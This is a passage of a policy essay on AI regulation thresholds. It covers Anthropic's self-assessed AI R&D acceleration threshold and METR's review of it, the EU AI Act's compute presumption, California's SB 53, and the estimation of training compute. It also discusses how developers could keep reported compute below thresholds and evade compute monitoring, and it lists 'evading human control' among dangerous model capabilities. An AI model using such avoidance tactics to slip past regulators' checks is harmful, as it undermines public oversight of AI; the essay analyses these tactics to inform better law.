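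On November 10, Anthropic stated in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing is about the company's expected progress and the system card is about a single model.

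METR had published its own findings five days before the filing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

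The threshold is 2, so this result is as inconclusive as 14 successes in 20 trials. METR also guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. A stricter rule that counted only that part would lower the estimate to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), assuming the effects of the different causes add together. But AI may already have been speeding up progress before October 2025. In that case, the baseline would be too fast for Anthropic's definition, and the true ratio would be higher than 1.9.

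People who knew the threshold's wording also disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97, so "less than two" was accurate but concealed how close the estimate was. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thought by November 6 that it had.

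Anthropic also had trouble defining its threshold for AI research, which it added in October 2024 and revised in March 2025, April 2026 and July 2026. The July revision addressed a case the earlier wording left unclear, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much. Anthropic decided this would not count, because the threshold was meant to identify self-reinforcing progress. It acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

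The word "expect" makes the threshold more useful as a warning. Zinner notes that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the company has already done the research behind it. But expectations are hard to check. Jackman's forecasts about electoral maps used public election results, so opposing experts could redo his calculations. Anthropic, by contrast, did not let METR publish the company's forecasts for future models. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could accelerate other developers.

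Anthropic was therefore judging itself, largely on private evidence, while preparing to sell about 801 million shares. This is less alarming given that a company can face legal liability for misleading investors, and that Anthropic announced it had crossed its own threshold. An outside check is still valuable. METR (2026) had found in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. For the autumn assessment, Bot Mutiny reports, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data, but the range of their estimate still included values on both sides of the threshold.

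### Whether a statute could use a capability score

Legislators have so far left capability thresholds mostly to the companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill as it stood that July, says the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' safety plans. The committee's amendments required developers to include capability thresholds in those plans and to disclose when a model exceeded them. The final law likewise requires large developers to describe their thresholds but sets none itself. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend leaving thresholds to companies because they have much of the technical expertise, as long as government bodies can verify what the companies say. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to define their own levels of risk.

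This approach produces information without requiring legislators to understand tests that will soon be out of date. But a developer can set its threshold just above what its newest model can do and then truthfully report that no model has crossed it. Developers can also choose different thresholds, so the public can't easily compare them.

California's legislators tried to describe dangerous abilities themselves. The July version of the bill listed carrying out or assisting a cyberattack, committing serious crimes with little human involvement, evading human control, and giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" at least suggests a comparison that testers could make, but "assisting a cyberattack" sets almost no minimum, because a model that writes a convincing email can assist one. The bill partly made up for this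 by also requiring a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in losses, before an ability counted towards a catastrophic risk.

The EU AI Act instead defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It allows regulators to assess them with benchmarks but doesn't set a cutoff score. A relative definition adjusts as the leading models improve, but it doesn't measure danger. If every leading model could help a novice make a weapon, a slightly less capable model that could do the same might fall outside the definition.

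A legislature could instead write a score on a named benchmark into law, such as 80 percent on a particular set of biology questions. This would probably be a mistake, although the rule would be clear and easy to apply. Developers could train a model to answer those questions badly while leaving its other knowledge intact, and even harmless models might soon exceed 80 percent. A party cannot manipulate the efficiency gap in this way, because the score changes only when the votes or seats change.

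A statute could set numbers and rules for testing that would remain useful after any particular test became too easy. It could set the confidence level at 95 percent, fix a minimum number of trials, and specify which side has the burden of proof when the confidence interval includes the threshold. It could also require testers to remove the model's safeguards and try as hard as a well-funded attacker would. The statute could then describe the dangerous ability in words and leave an agency to choose the tests and passing scores.

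Someone would still have to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies results against published criteria. In their view, developers can act quickly but lack independent verification, and regulators who set statutory thresholds have authority but are slow and imprecise. METR's experience suggests that an independent body would need access to private data, the right to publish its reasons, and enough staff to examine several companies at once. Legislators could keep the workload manageable by using compute as a first filter, although it would miss some dangerous models.

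## Choosing the legal effect and the value of an AI threshold

A legislature that uses compute as a first filter should decide what happens to models above the threshold before setting it, because the consequences determine how many harmless models it can acceptably cover. Fifty needless licence applications a year could delay much of an industry's work, while the same number of needless reports would be only a nuisance.

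The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change while the number stays the same. Developers above the EU's 10^25 threshold have had extra duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to three-quarters of that turnover, although the Commission notes that small companies get special consideration over penalties. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). These powers apply to all general-purpose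 models, but developers above 10^25 have more duties for the Commission to enforce.

### How the European presumption works

The AI Act places those extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities (those of the most advanced models), which the Commission presumes above 10^25, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

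Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates its total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the calculation. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its compute in case it later exceeds it.

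The developer can send arguments against the classification with its notification. It bears the burden of proof, as a state would under the Freedom to Vote Act's presumption against skewed maps. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark scores, or forecasts of those scores if training isn't finished. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.2 × 10^25 should have an easier case than one at 5 × 10^26.

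A developer can also argue that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports this reading because the Act defines systemic risk separately, and high-impact capabilities alone do not meet that definition. The Commission allows the argument but will not accept safeguards as a reason. A filter that blocks dangerous questions leaves the ability in the model, and a developer that escaped classification because of its filter would no longer have the duties that require it to keep the filter working. Leaving virology papers out of the training data is a harder case, because it could count as a safeguard or as evidence that the model never gained the ability.

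The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer. The developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

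*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3, a model for designing proteins, as a candidate for designation. Its training took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that legislators had biological risks in mind. The Commission would first have to find that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which could be difficult because its guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as predicting the weather, even if they took 10^24 operations to train.

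### No known rebuttals or designations

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission ruling on a rebuttal or designating a model below the threshold. It also does not seem to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. But it has begun to supervise the providers of such models. Its first formal information requests, sent on August 24, included additional questions for these providers about their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

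Some developers may have tried even though no decisions are public. The Commission must give its reasons to the developer, but Article 52 does not require it to publish them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that the scientific panel's 60 experts had only recently held their first meeting when enforcement began, so the panel could hardly have issued an alert much earlier. Some of the developers with the best arguments have also had little reason to hurry. Older models are the most likely to have fallen behind the most advanced ones, and those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

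Rebuttals could become common because the threshold is fixed, while the Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, tens of models were likely, as of April 2026, to pass the threshold within months. Many of them will be well behind the most advanced models and will have a plausible case for rebuttal.

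If many developers can rebut the presumption, crossing the threshold is weak evidence about a model, and the Commission has to examine each case anyway. Under the Act's recitals, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk.

### The number as a definition

California and New York instead put 10^26 into the definition of a frontier model, so the only possible dispute is over the amount of compute. A developer cannot avoid the definition by arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless, and officials cannot add a model that falls below it.

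This is a reasonable way to treat harmless models above the line, because the duties are light. A developer could easily spend more applying for an exemption than publishing a short report. The lack of a power to add models below the line is harder to defend, because some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 fell below 10^26, and California cannot bring them under its reporting rules without changing the law.

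### Weighing the two kinds of error

The legal effect of a threshold determines its best value. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that developers release 100 models a year and that 10 of them are dangerous.

| Threshold | Models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 60 | 51 | 9 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

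Suppose covering a harmless model does 1 unit of harm and missing a dangerous one does k units. The total harm is then 51 + k at the lower threshold and 7 + 5k at the higher one. These are equal when k is 11, so the lower threshold is better if missing a dangerous model is more than 11 times as harmful as covering a harmless one.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 brings in 48 more models, 44 harmless and 4 dangerous, so the law covers 11 more harmless models for each additional dangerous one. This ratio depends only on the models between the two thresholds, so a drafter choosing between them doesn't need to know anything about the models above or below both.

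A heavier legal duty costs the developer of a harmless model more, which lowers k, but it may also prevent more harm, which raises k. The next table applies the same thresholds to a reporting duty and a licence, again with invented amounts.

| | Reporting duty | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by covering one dangerous model | $5 million | $30 million |
| Cost of covering one harmless model | $0.2 million | $6 million |
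| k | 25 | 5 |
| Total cost of errors at 10^25 | $15.2 million | $336 million |
| Total cost of errors at 10^26 | $26.4 million | $192 million |

The reporting duty works better at 10^25 and the licence at 10^26, although the models are the same in both cases. A licence at 10^25 would be worse than no licence, because it would cost $336 million, while missing all ten dangerous models would cost $300 million.

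A duty that costs very little to meet may not need a threshold. Of the 40 models below 10^25, one is dangerous and 39 are harmless, so covering all of them is worthwhile if k is above 39. This supports the California Government Operations Agency's proposal to set baseline standards for every AI company, as long as those standards cost very little to meet.

### Too few disasters to count

Nobody can fill in these tables with real figures. The answer depends heavily on how many of the 48 models between the lines are dangerous. If two were dangerous instead of four, the break-even value of k would rise from 11 to 23, and if eight were, it would fall to 5.

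The safety record so far cannot settle that number. Suppose 30 similar models have been in use without causing a catastrophe. Even if each had a 9.5 percent chance of causing one, there would still be a 5 percent chance of such a clean record, so the record is compatible with a risk per model anywhere from almost zero to nearly one in ten. The record is also hard to interpret because a dangerous model whose safeguards worked looks like a false positive afterwards.

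The possibility of a disaster makes k even less certain, because k then depends on small probabilities that no one can currently measure. Suppose a missed model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which a licence would have prevented. The expected loss is $1 billion and a needless licence costs $6 million, so k is 167 and the government should license every model. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million, k is only 1.7, and the higher line is better.

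Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe this as an evidence dilemma, in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work and those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence about risks. But that evidence comes mostly from models above the threshold, so a regulator with a 10^26 threshold learns much about its false positives but very little about the dangerous models it misses. This is another reason to set a low threshold for reporting, even if a legislature sets a high one for everything else.

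The calculation is still useful for testing an argument. With the invented figures, a legislator who prefers 10^26 for a reporting duty must believe that missing a dangerous model does less harm than 11 needless reports. Few people would say that openly. Someone who does not believe it must dispute the estimated number of dangerous models or accept the lower threshold.

### What a regulator can examine

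Instead of estimating danger, a drafter can base the threshold on how many models the regulator can handle. Erben and colleagues did this when they proposed covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought compute was better suited to identifying the leading models than to tracking a fixed level of capability.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work. At that rate, 20 assessments would keep roughly 12 people busy for a year. METR examined only one kind of risk, so a full review of 20 models would need considerably more people.

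The regulator's capacity is a sensible basis for setting a threshold when the duties require it to examine each model. Capacity matters much less for reports, since an agency can receive 60 and study the ten most worrying. The legislature must also define what counts as one model. The Commission treats every version a developer derives from the same large training run as a single model, so 20 models by that definition could include many more releases.

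This method is weak because a regulator's budget has no connection with the number of dangerous models. In the invented example, the 10^26 threshold covers 12 models, which is within the proposed range, but misses half of the dangerous ones. If the legislature cut the agency's budget, the same reasoning would raise the threshold even though no model had become safer. A developer also cannot know before training whether its model will rank among the top 20, because that depends on what its competitors are building. The law would still need a compute figure, based on a forecast of how many models will exceed it.

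### A past model as the reference

A legislature can also set the threshold near the compute used to train a model that experts have already studied. The EU's threshold works roughly this way, with GPT-4 as the reference. People can test the reference model and see what happened after its release, so they can debate the threshold using evidence about a real model.

But GPT-4 represented the state of the art rather than a particular danger, and people understand such models better after years of public use. The first model to raise a specific concern would be a better reference for a law against catastrophic harm. Claude Opus 4 is a candidate, because Anthropic was unsure whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

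Even then, the drafter can't tell from one model how many harmless models lie above the threshold or how many dangerous ones lie below it. Another developer with better methods might reach the same ability with much less compute. The drafter could allow for this by setting the threshold at, say, a fifth of the reference model's compute, but that margin would be a guess. The legislature would also need the developer to disclose how much compute the reference model used.

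### Tiers with growing duties

Legislators can attach different duties to different thresholds. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The usual indicator that a model is general-purpose is the use of 10^23 operations in training. Above 10^25 operations, developers also have systemic-risk duties, such as testing the model and protecting it against theft. California instead separates its two tiers by the developer's revenue.

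Tiers let a drafter set the threshold for each duty according to how burdensome that duty is. In the invented example, reporting starts at 10^25 and licensing at 10^26. Tiers also reduce the burden added at each threshold, so a developer just above one is at less of a disadvantage.

The procedure for exceptions can vary with the tier too. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of a model that only transcribes speech can decide for itself that the model is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 operations. A developer above 10^25 has to notify the Commission and persuade it to grant an exception. The stricter procedure makes sense because a developer who wrongly leaves the upper tier avoids safety testing, rather than just some paperwork as in the lower tier.

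The drawback of tiers is that each needs its own number, and legislators barely have the evidence to justify even one. If the numbers also stay fixed as training runs grow, more new models will fall in the upper tier, until nearly every new general-purpose model has the heaviest duties.

### Adding and releasing models

A power to make exceptions can correct some of a threshold's errors, but officials will make mistakes of their own. In the invented example with a line at 10^25, suppose the regulator releases 30 harmless models after hearing from their developers but also wrongly releases one dangerous model. The weighted total of errors changes from 51 + k to 21 + 2k, so the power lowers the total only if k is below 30. For the licence, where k is 5, the total falls from 56 to 31, about the same as the 32 at the higher line. For the reporting duty, where k is 25, it falls only from 76 to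 71, and the cost of hearing the cases could easily cancel the gain.

Now suppose the line is at 10^26 and the regulator can add models. It adds two of the five dangerous models below the line, but also three harmless ones. The loss changes from 7 + 5k to 10 + 3k, which is an improvement whenever k is above 1.5. On these figures, the power to add models is worthwhile for both duties. A reporting duty at 10^25 would help the regulator find models it might move into a stricter tier at 10^26.

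Both powers make the law less predictable. The developer of a biological model below the threshold has to guess whether officials will consider the model dangerous, because the Act lists criteria without weighting them. The Commission has also put further work on the systemic-risk criteria aside for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A developer above the threshold who has a good rebuttal doesn't know when it will get an answer, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

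The EU has limited one part of this problem. Unlike Georgia's mapmakers under the 10 percent population rule, a developer whose model is below 10^25 does not risk learning later that it had broken the law, because its duties begin only with designation. But those duties may come too late. If the model was dangerous from the start, its developer may have trained it, and perhaps had it stolen, without the security the Act would have required.

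A legislature that wants such powers could make them more predictable by setting a deadline for each decision and requiring the reasons to be published, with trade secrets removed. Developers could then compare their models with earlier cases. The European Commission's list would show which models it had classified, but without reasons it would give developers little help in predicting how the Commission would classify a borderline model.

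## Measuring compute near the line and preventing avoidance

Exceptions matter only after a developer has worked out which side of the threshold its model is on. Developers estimate a model's compute because no meter records it. Near the threshold, the side a model falls on can depend on the estimation method, which operations the developer includes, and which answer the developer would prefer.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

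A developer can start from the model. The usual six operations per parameter for each token consist of about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. As a formula:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and by 6 gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. According to Erben and colleagues, a more detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25.

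The word "active" matters because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so a developer who entered the full number would overstate its compute by a factor of 18.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and reported about 30.8 million chip-hours for this model, equivalent to running all of them for 78 days. An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, roughly what Meta reported, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16 percent above the model-based figure.

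Utilisation is the least certain part of the estimate because it varies widely, usually between 20 and 60 percent. The peak speed depends on the number format. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the peak speed for the wrong format can halve or double the estimate.

One of the European Commission's worked examples looks wrong. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 operations for a language model with a billion parameters, based on 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent. By the model-based formula, that would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the Commission's list. The chips probably ran far below 50 percent utilisation or spent some of those hours on other work.

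### A factor of two at 10^25

Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two. Their own comparison of 23 pairs of estimates found an average ratio of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference would not be unusual.

Llama 3.1 405B is at nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25, so an error of that size would still leave it above the line. For a model near the threshold, the same error can determine which side it falls on. If the model-based method gives 7.2 × 10^24 and the hardware-based method gives twice as much, the first estimate is below the threshold and the second is above it.

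| Figure used | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based estimate | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Hardware-based estimate | 1.44 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (square root of their product) | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean (twice their product, divided by their sum) | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and average them, but they specify the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex. A statute that requires an average therefore has to state which mean to use.

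The European Commission instead lets developers choose either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. A drafter could borrow the courts' approach to IQ scores and require notification whenever an estimate's margin of error reaches the threshold. For estimates with a 30 percent margin, that would lower the line to 7.7 × 10^24. Some developers below 10^25 would have to notify needlessly, but they would have a reason to keep good records, because a developer that could show its estimate was accurate to within 5 percent would not have to notify until 9.5 × 10^24.

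### What counts as training

The SB 53 definition, as the California Department of Technology reproduces it, lists only the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training process rewards the better ones. The Commission's general rule is broader and says that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.

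| Computation | California's SB 53 | European Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Not mentioned | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Not mentioned | Not counted |
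| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not mentioned | Not counted |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated, and generating it can account for most of the total compute. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates ten answers for every one that its developer keeps for training. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so each token kept takes 26 operations per parameter instead of six. If the developer keeps a trillion tokens, training on them takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations. Including generation raises the figure to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold even without the original training run. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether a developer should count the generation.

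When Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by having it play Go against itself, choosing each move took about 540 times as much computation as learning from it. Erben and colleagues would count the computation spent choosing moves, because the moves were useful mainly to the program learning from them. They would leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data that any developer could reuse, partly because auditors can't easily tell which text in a dataset came from a model.

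The Commission's distinction between public and private data is easier to apply, but it gives a developer close to the line an incentive to publish its synthetic data. The developer could then argue that the compute used to generate the data no longer counts, even though publication would not make the model any less capable. Having to share the data with competitors should discourage most developers from doing this.

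Distillation leaves a larger gap. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a company that trains a large model, never offers it in the EU, and uses it to train a smaller one that it sells there. Suppose the large model has 400 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train. It generates 10 trillion tokens for a model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 8 × 10^24 operations and training on it takes 1.2 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 9.2 × 10^24, just under the threshold, because the large model's training doesn't count.

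There is a reasonable case for that exclusion. Developers can use one large model to train dozens of small ones, and counting all of the large model's compute each time would put even a weak model over the threshold. A developer that uses another company's model this way may also not know how much compute that company used. The large model may still be covered by the rules, because the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it supplies to others.

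Leaving out failed experiments is easier to defend. Researchers learn from them, but they also learn from published papers, and nobody proposes counting the compute used to produce those papers. Developers should still have to record which runs they excluded, because otherwise they could relabel an early stage of training as an experiment.

### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model was subject to systemic-risk duties, so is the modified one. A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

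The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number of operations would cover light changes to large models but miss thorough changes to small ones.

Under California's law, by contrast, the compute of the original run counts towards whether a model is a frontier model, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. This keeps a small firm that lightly adjusts a very large model from counting as a frontier developer. The table shows how the two approaches seem to apply when company B modifies company A's model.

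| A's training | B's modification | EU systemic-risk duties | California frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Both | Neither |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Neither, although the total is above 10^25 | Neither |
| 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Both | Neither, although the total is above 10^26 |

Few companies come near the one-third threshold. Even DeepSeek used only about 20 percent of R1's compute budget for post-training, according to Erben and colleagues. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and calls it mainly forward-looking.

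The one-third rule spares small companies and helps identify who has rebuilt a model, but it is a poor guide to who has made one dangerous. Removing a model's safety training can cost less than $200, which buys far less than a third of the compute used to train the original.

### How a sharp line changes behaviour

Clustering below a threshold has been measured well in France, where companies with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council, among other duties. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Without a threshold, the two numbers should be almost equal. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated in 2016 that these rules cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

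Some of those companies may have had more employees than they admitted. Researchers at INSEE, the French statistics office, found much weaker clustering in payroll records than in the figures companies gave the tax authorities. AI regulators also depend on what companies tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

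US limits on chip exports had a faster effect. In October 2022 the government restricted sales to China of chips that met or exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of connections to other chips. The performance score multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processed. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 against a limit of 4,800, and its connections ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same computing performance but connections of 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

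Slower connections make it harder to train a large model on many chips, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The government had restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by lowering connection speed, which mattered less to its customers. AI laws that apply only to developers above both a compute and a revenue threshold have the same weakness, since a developer can avoid the law by reducing whichever is easier to reduce.

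In October 2023 the government dropped the connection limit, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It kept 4,800 as the main performance limit and added a lower tier starting at 2,400. It also limited performance per square millimetre, so that buyers could not get around the rules with many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. This time Nvidia had to give up much of the chip's computing performance to stay under the line, which was closer to what the government wanted.

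### Avoidance or ordinary efficiency

Nvidia designed its chips to comply, which a company is entitled to do. The avoidance that should worry a drafter is a change that lowers the number without reducing the danger, such as splitting one training run between two companies or publishing a dataset only to remove it from the count.

A developer may also fall below a threshold because it has found a better way to train, which companies have strong reasons to look for even without a law. At Clark's 2024 prices, halving a run of 10^26 operations would save about $35 million, far more than California's reporting duties are likely to cost. So when Anthropic releases capable models that took less than 10^26 operations, it is more plausibly saving money than evading the law, especially since it has argued for a lower threshold.

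A very small reduction is more suspicious, much as Georgia's two maps with deviations of 9.98 percent were. If a developer cut a planned run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25, it would save only about $4 million at those prices. But regulators are unlikely to find a pattern like the French one in the data, because France has thousands of companies near 50 employees, whereas only a few dozen models might be near a compute threshold. Errors of 30 percent would also blur any cluster.

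Some methods of staying below a compute threshold could be either avoidance or ordinary design choices. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training, but that a developer could reach with 10^24 by letting the model make many attempts when people use it. A developer might choose this design to avoid the law, or because few of its customers need the ability and only those who do would pay for the extra attempts. Either way, the regulator misses the model. Punishing the developer makes sense only if it meant to avoid the law, and if it didn't, the remedy is a better threshold.

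### Remedies and what they cost

Aggregation rules prevent a developer from dividing a large total into several small ones. The European Commission counts the compute for later work that others do on the developer's behalf. It also requires a developer that combines existing models to add up the compute behind them. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the compute behind the largest of those models, since combining them may add little ability. For ten models of 9 × 10^24 operations each, the Commission's total is 9 × 10^25 and theirs is 9 × 10^24. They acknowledge that their approach could let developers hide compute. The Commission's sum is safer for a first filter, particularly because a developer can rebut the presumption.

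California adds the revenue of affiliates together, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention adding their compute. Two affiliates that each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to one model could argue that neither had crossed the line. A sentence in the statute requiring their compute to be added would settle this, and a corporate group could comply easily because it can get its own records.

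Exemptions for minor operations need similar care. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers needn't track in detail activities that make up less than 20 percent of the total. This saves developers work when a model is far from the threshold. Near the threshold, a developer could count 8.1 × 10^24 operations and leave out another 1.9 × 10^24, which is only 19 percent of the true total of 10^25.

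Early notice makes it harder to adjust the figures afterwards, because the developer commits to an estimate before it knows how the model will turn out. Erben and colleagues think the best time for notice is when a company commits its chips, between a few days and four weeks before training starts. They would require a fuller report after training and another on the finished model. However, the first notice contains little about risk, and plans may change during a run that lasts months. Developers that train their models continuously may not have a clear starting point.

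Outside checks are best at catching large lies about compute. Ansari rates monitoring through cloud providers' billing records as ready to use, but it misses companies that own their chips and can miss those that spread a training run across several providers. Software can identify AI training from patterns of activity with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips could do better, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

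A regulator can also compare a developer's two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a violation, but a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 for a run of 3 × 10^25 would pass that check because the gap is only about threefold. They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, though an efficient developer would look as suspicious as a dishonest one. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments to inspect many of the records. Protecting whistleblowers is cheaper, and an employee may know why a run stopped just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24.

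An anti-avoidance clause lets officials disregard an arrangement made mainly to escape a rule. The clause in the EU's 2016 directive against tax avoidance covers arrangements that are not genuine and whose main purposes include a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law. A similar clause for AI could cover tricks that its drafters had not foreseen. But officials would have to prove motive, and a developer can nearly always give a commercial reason for making a model smaller or cheaper. A broad clause would also worry honest developers whose models happen to fall just below the line.

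A narrower clause could name the conduct it covers, such as dividing a training run between companies that act together or publishing data just before filing an estimate. A developer that did one of these things would have to show that it had a genuine reason other than avoiding the threshold. Reducing the size of a run to stay below the threshold should remain lawful, because the developer gives up some capability by doing so, and a rule against staying below the threshold would leave it with no fixed position.

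## Keeping the threshold current when AI changes faster than electoral maps

A compute threshold can become outdated even when every developer obeys it, and rules against avoidance do not solve that problem. This is where compute thresholds differ most from efficiency gap cutoffs. A 7 percent efficiency gap represents the same share of votes today as it did in 1972, and it keeps that meaning when legislators redraw a map, as several states have done mid-decade since 2025. A training run of 10^26 operations, however, produces a more capable model each year because developers keep finding better designs, data and training methods.

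Some older cutoffs also become outdated, but slowly. Average performance on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade for much of the 20th century, so test designers periodically reset the average to 100. At 3 percent inflation, California's $500 million revenue threshold loses about 6 percent of its real value in two years, whereas a compute threshold can become wrong by a factor of ten in about the same time.

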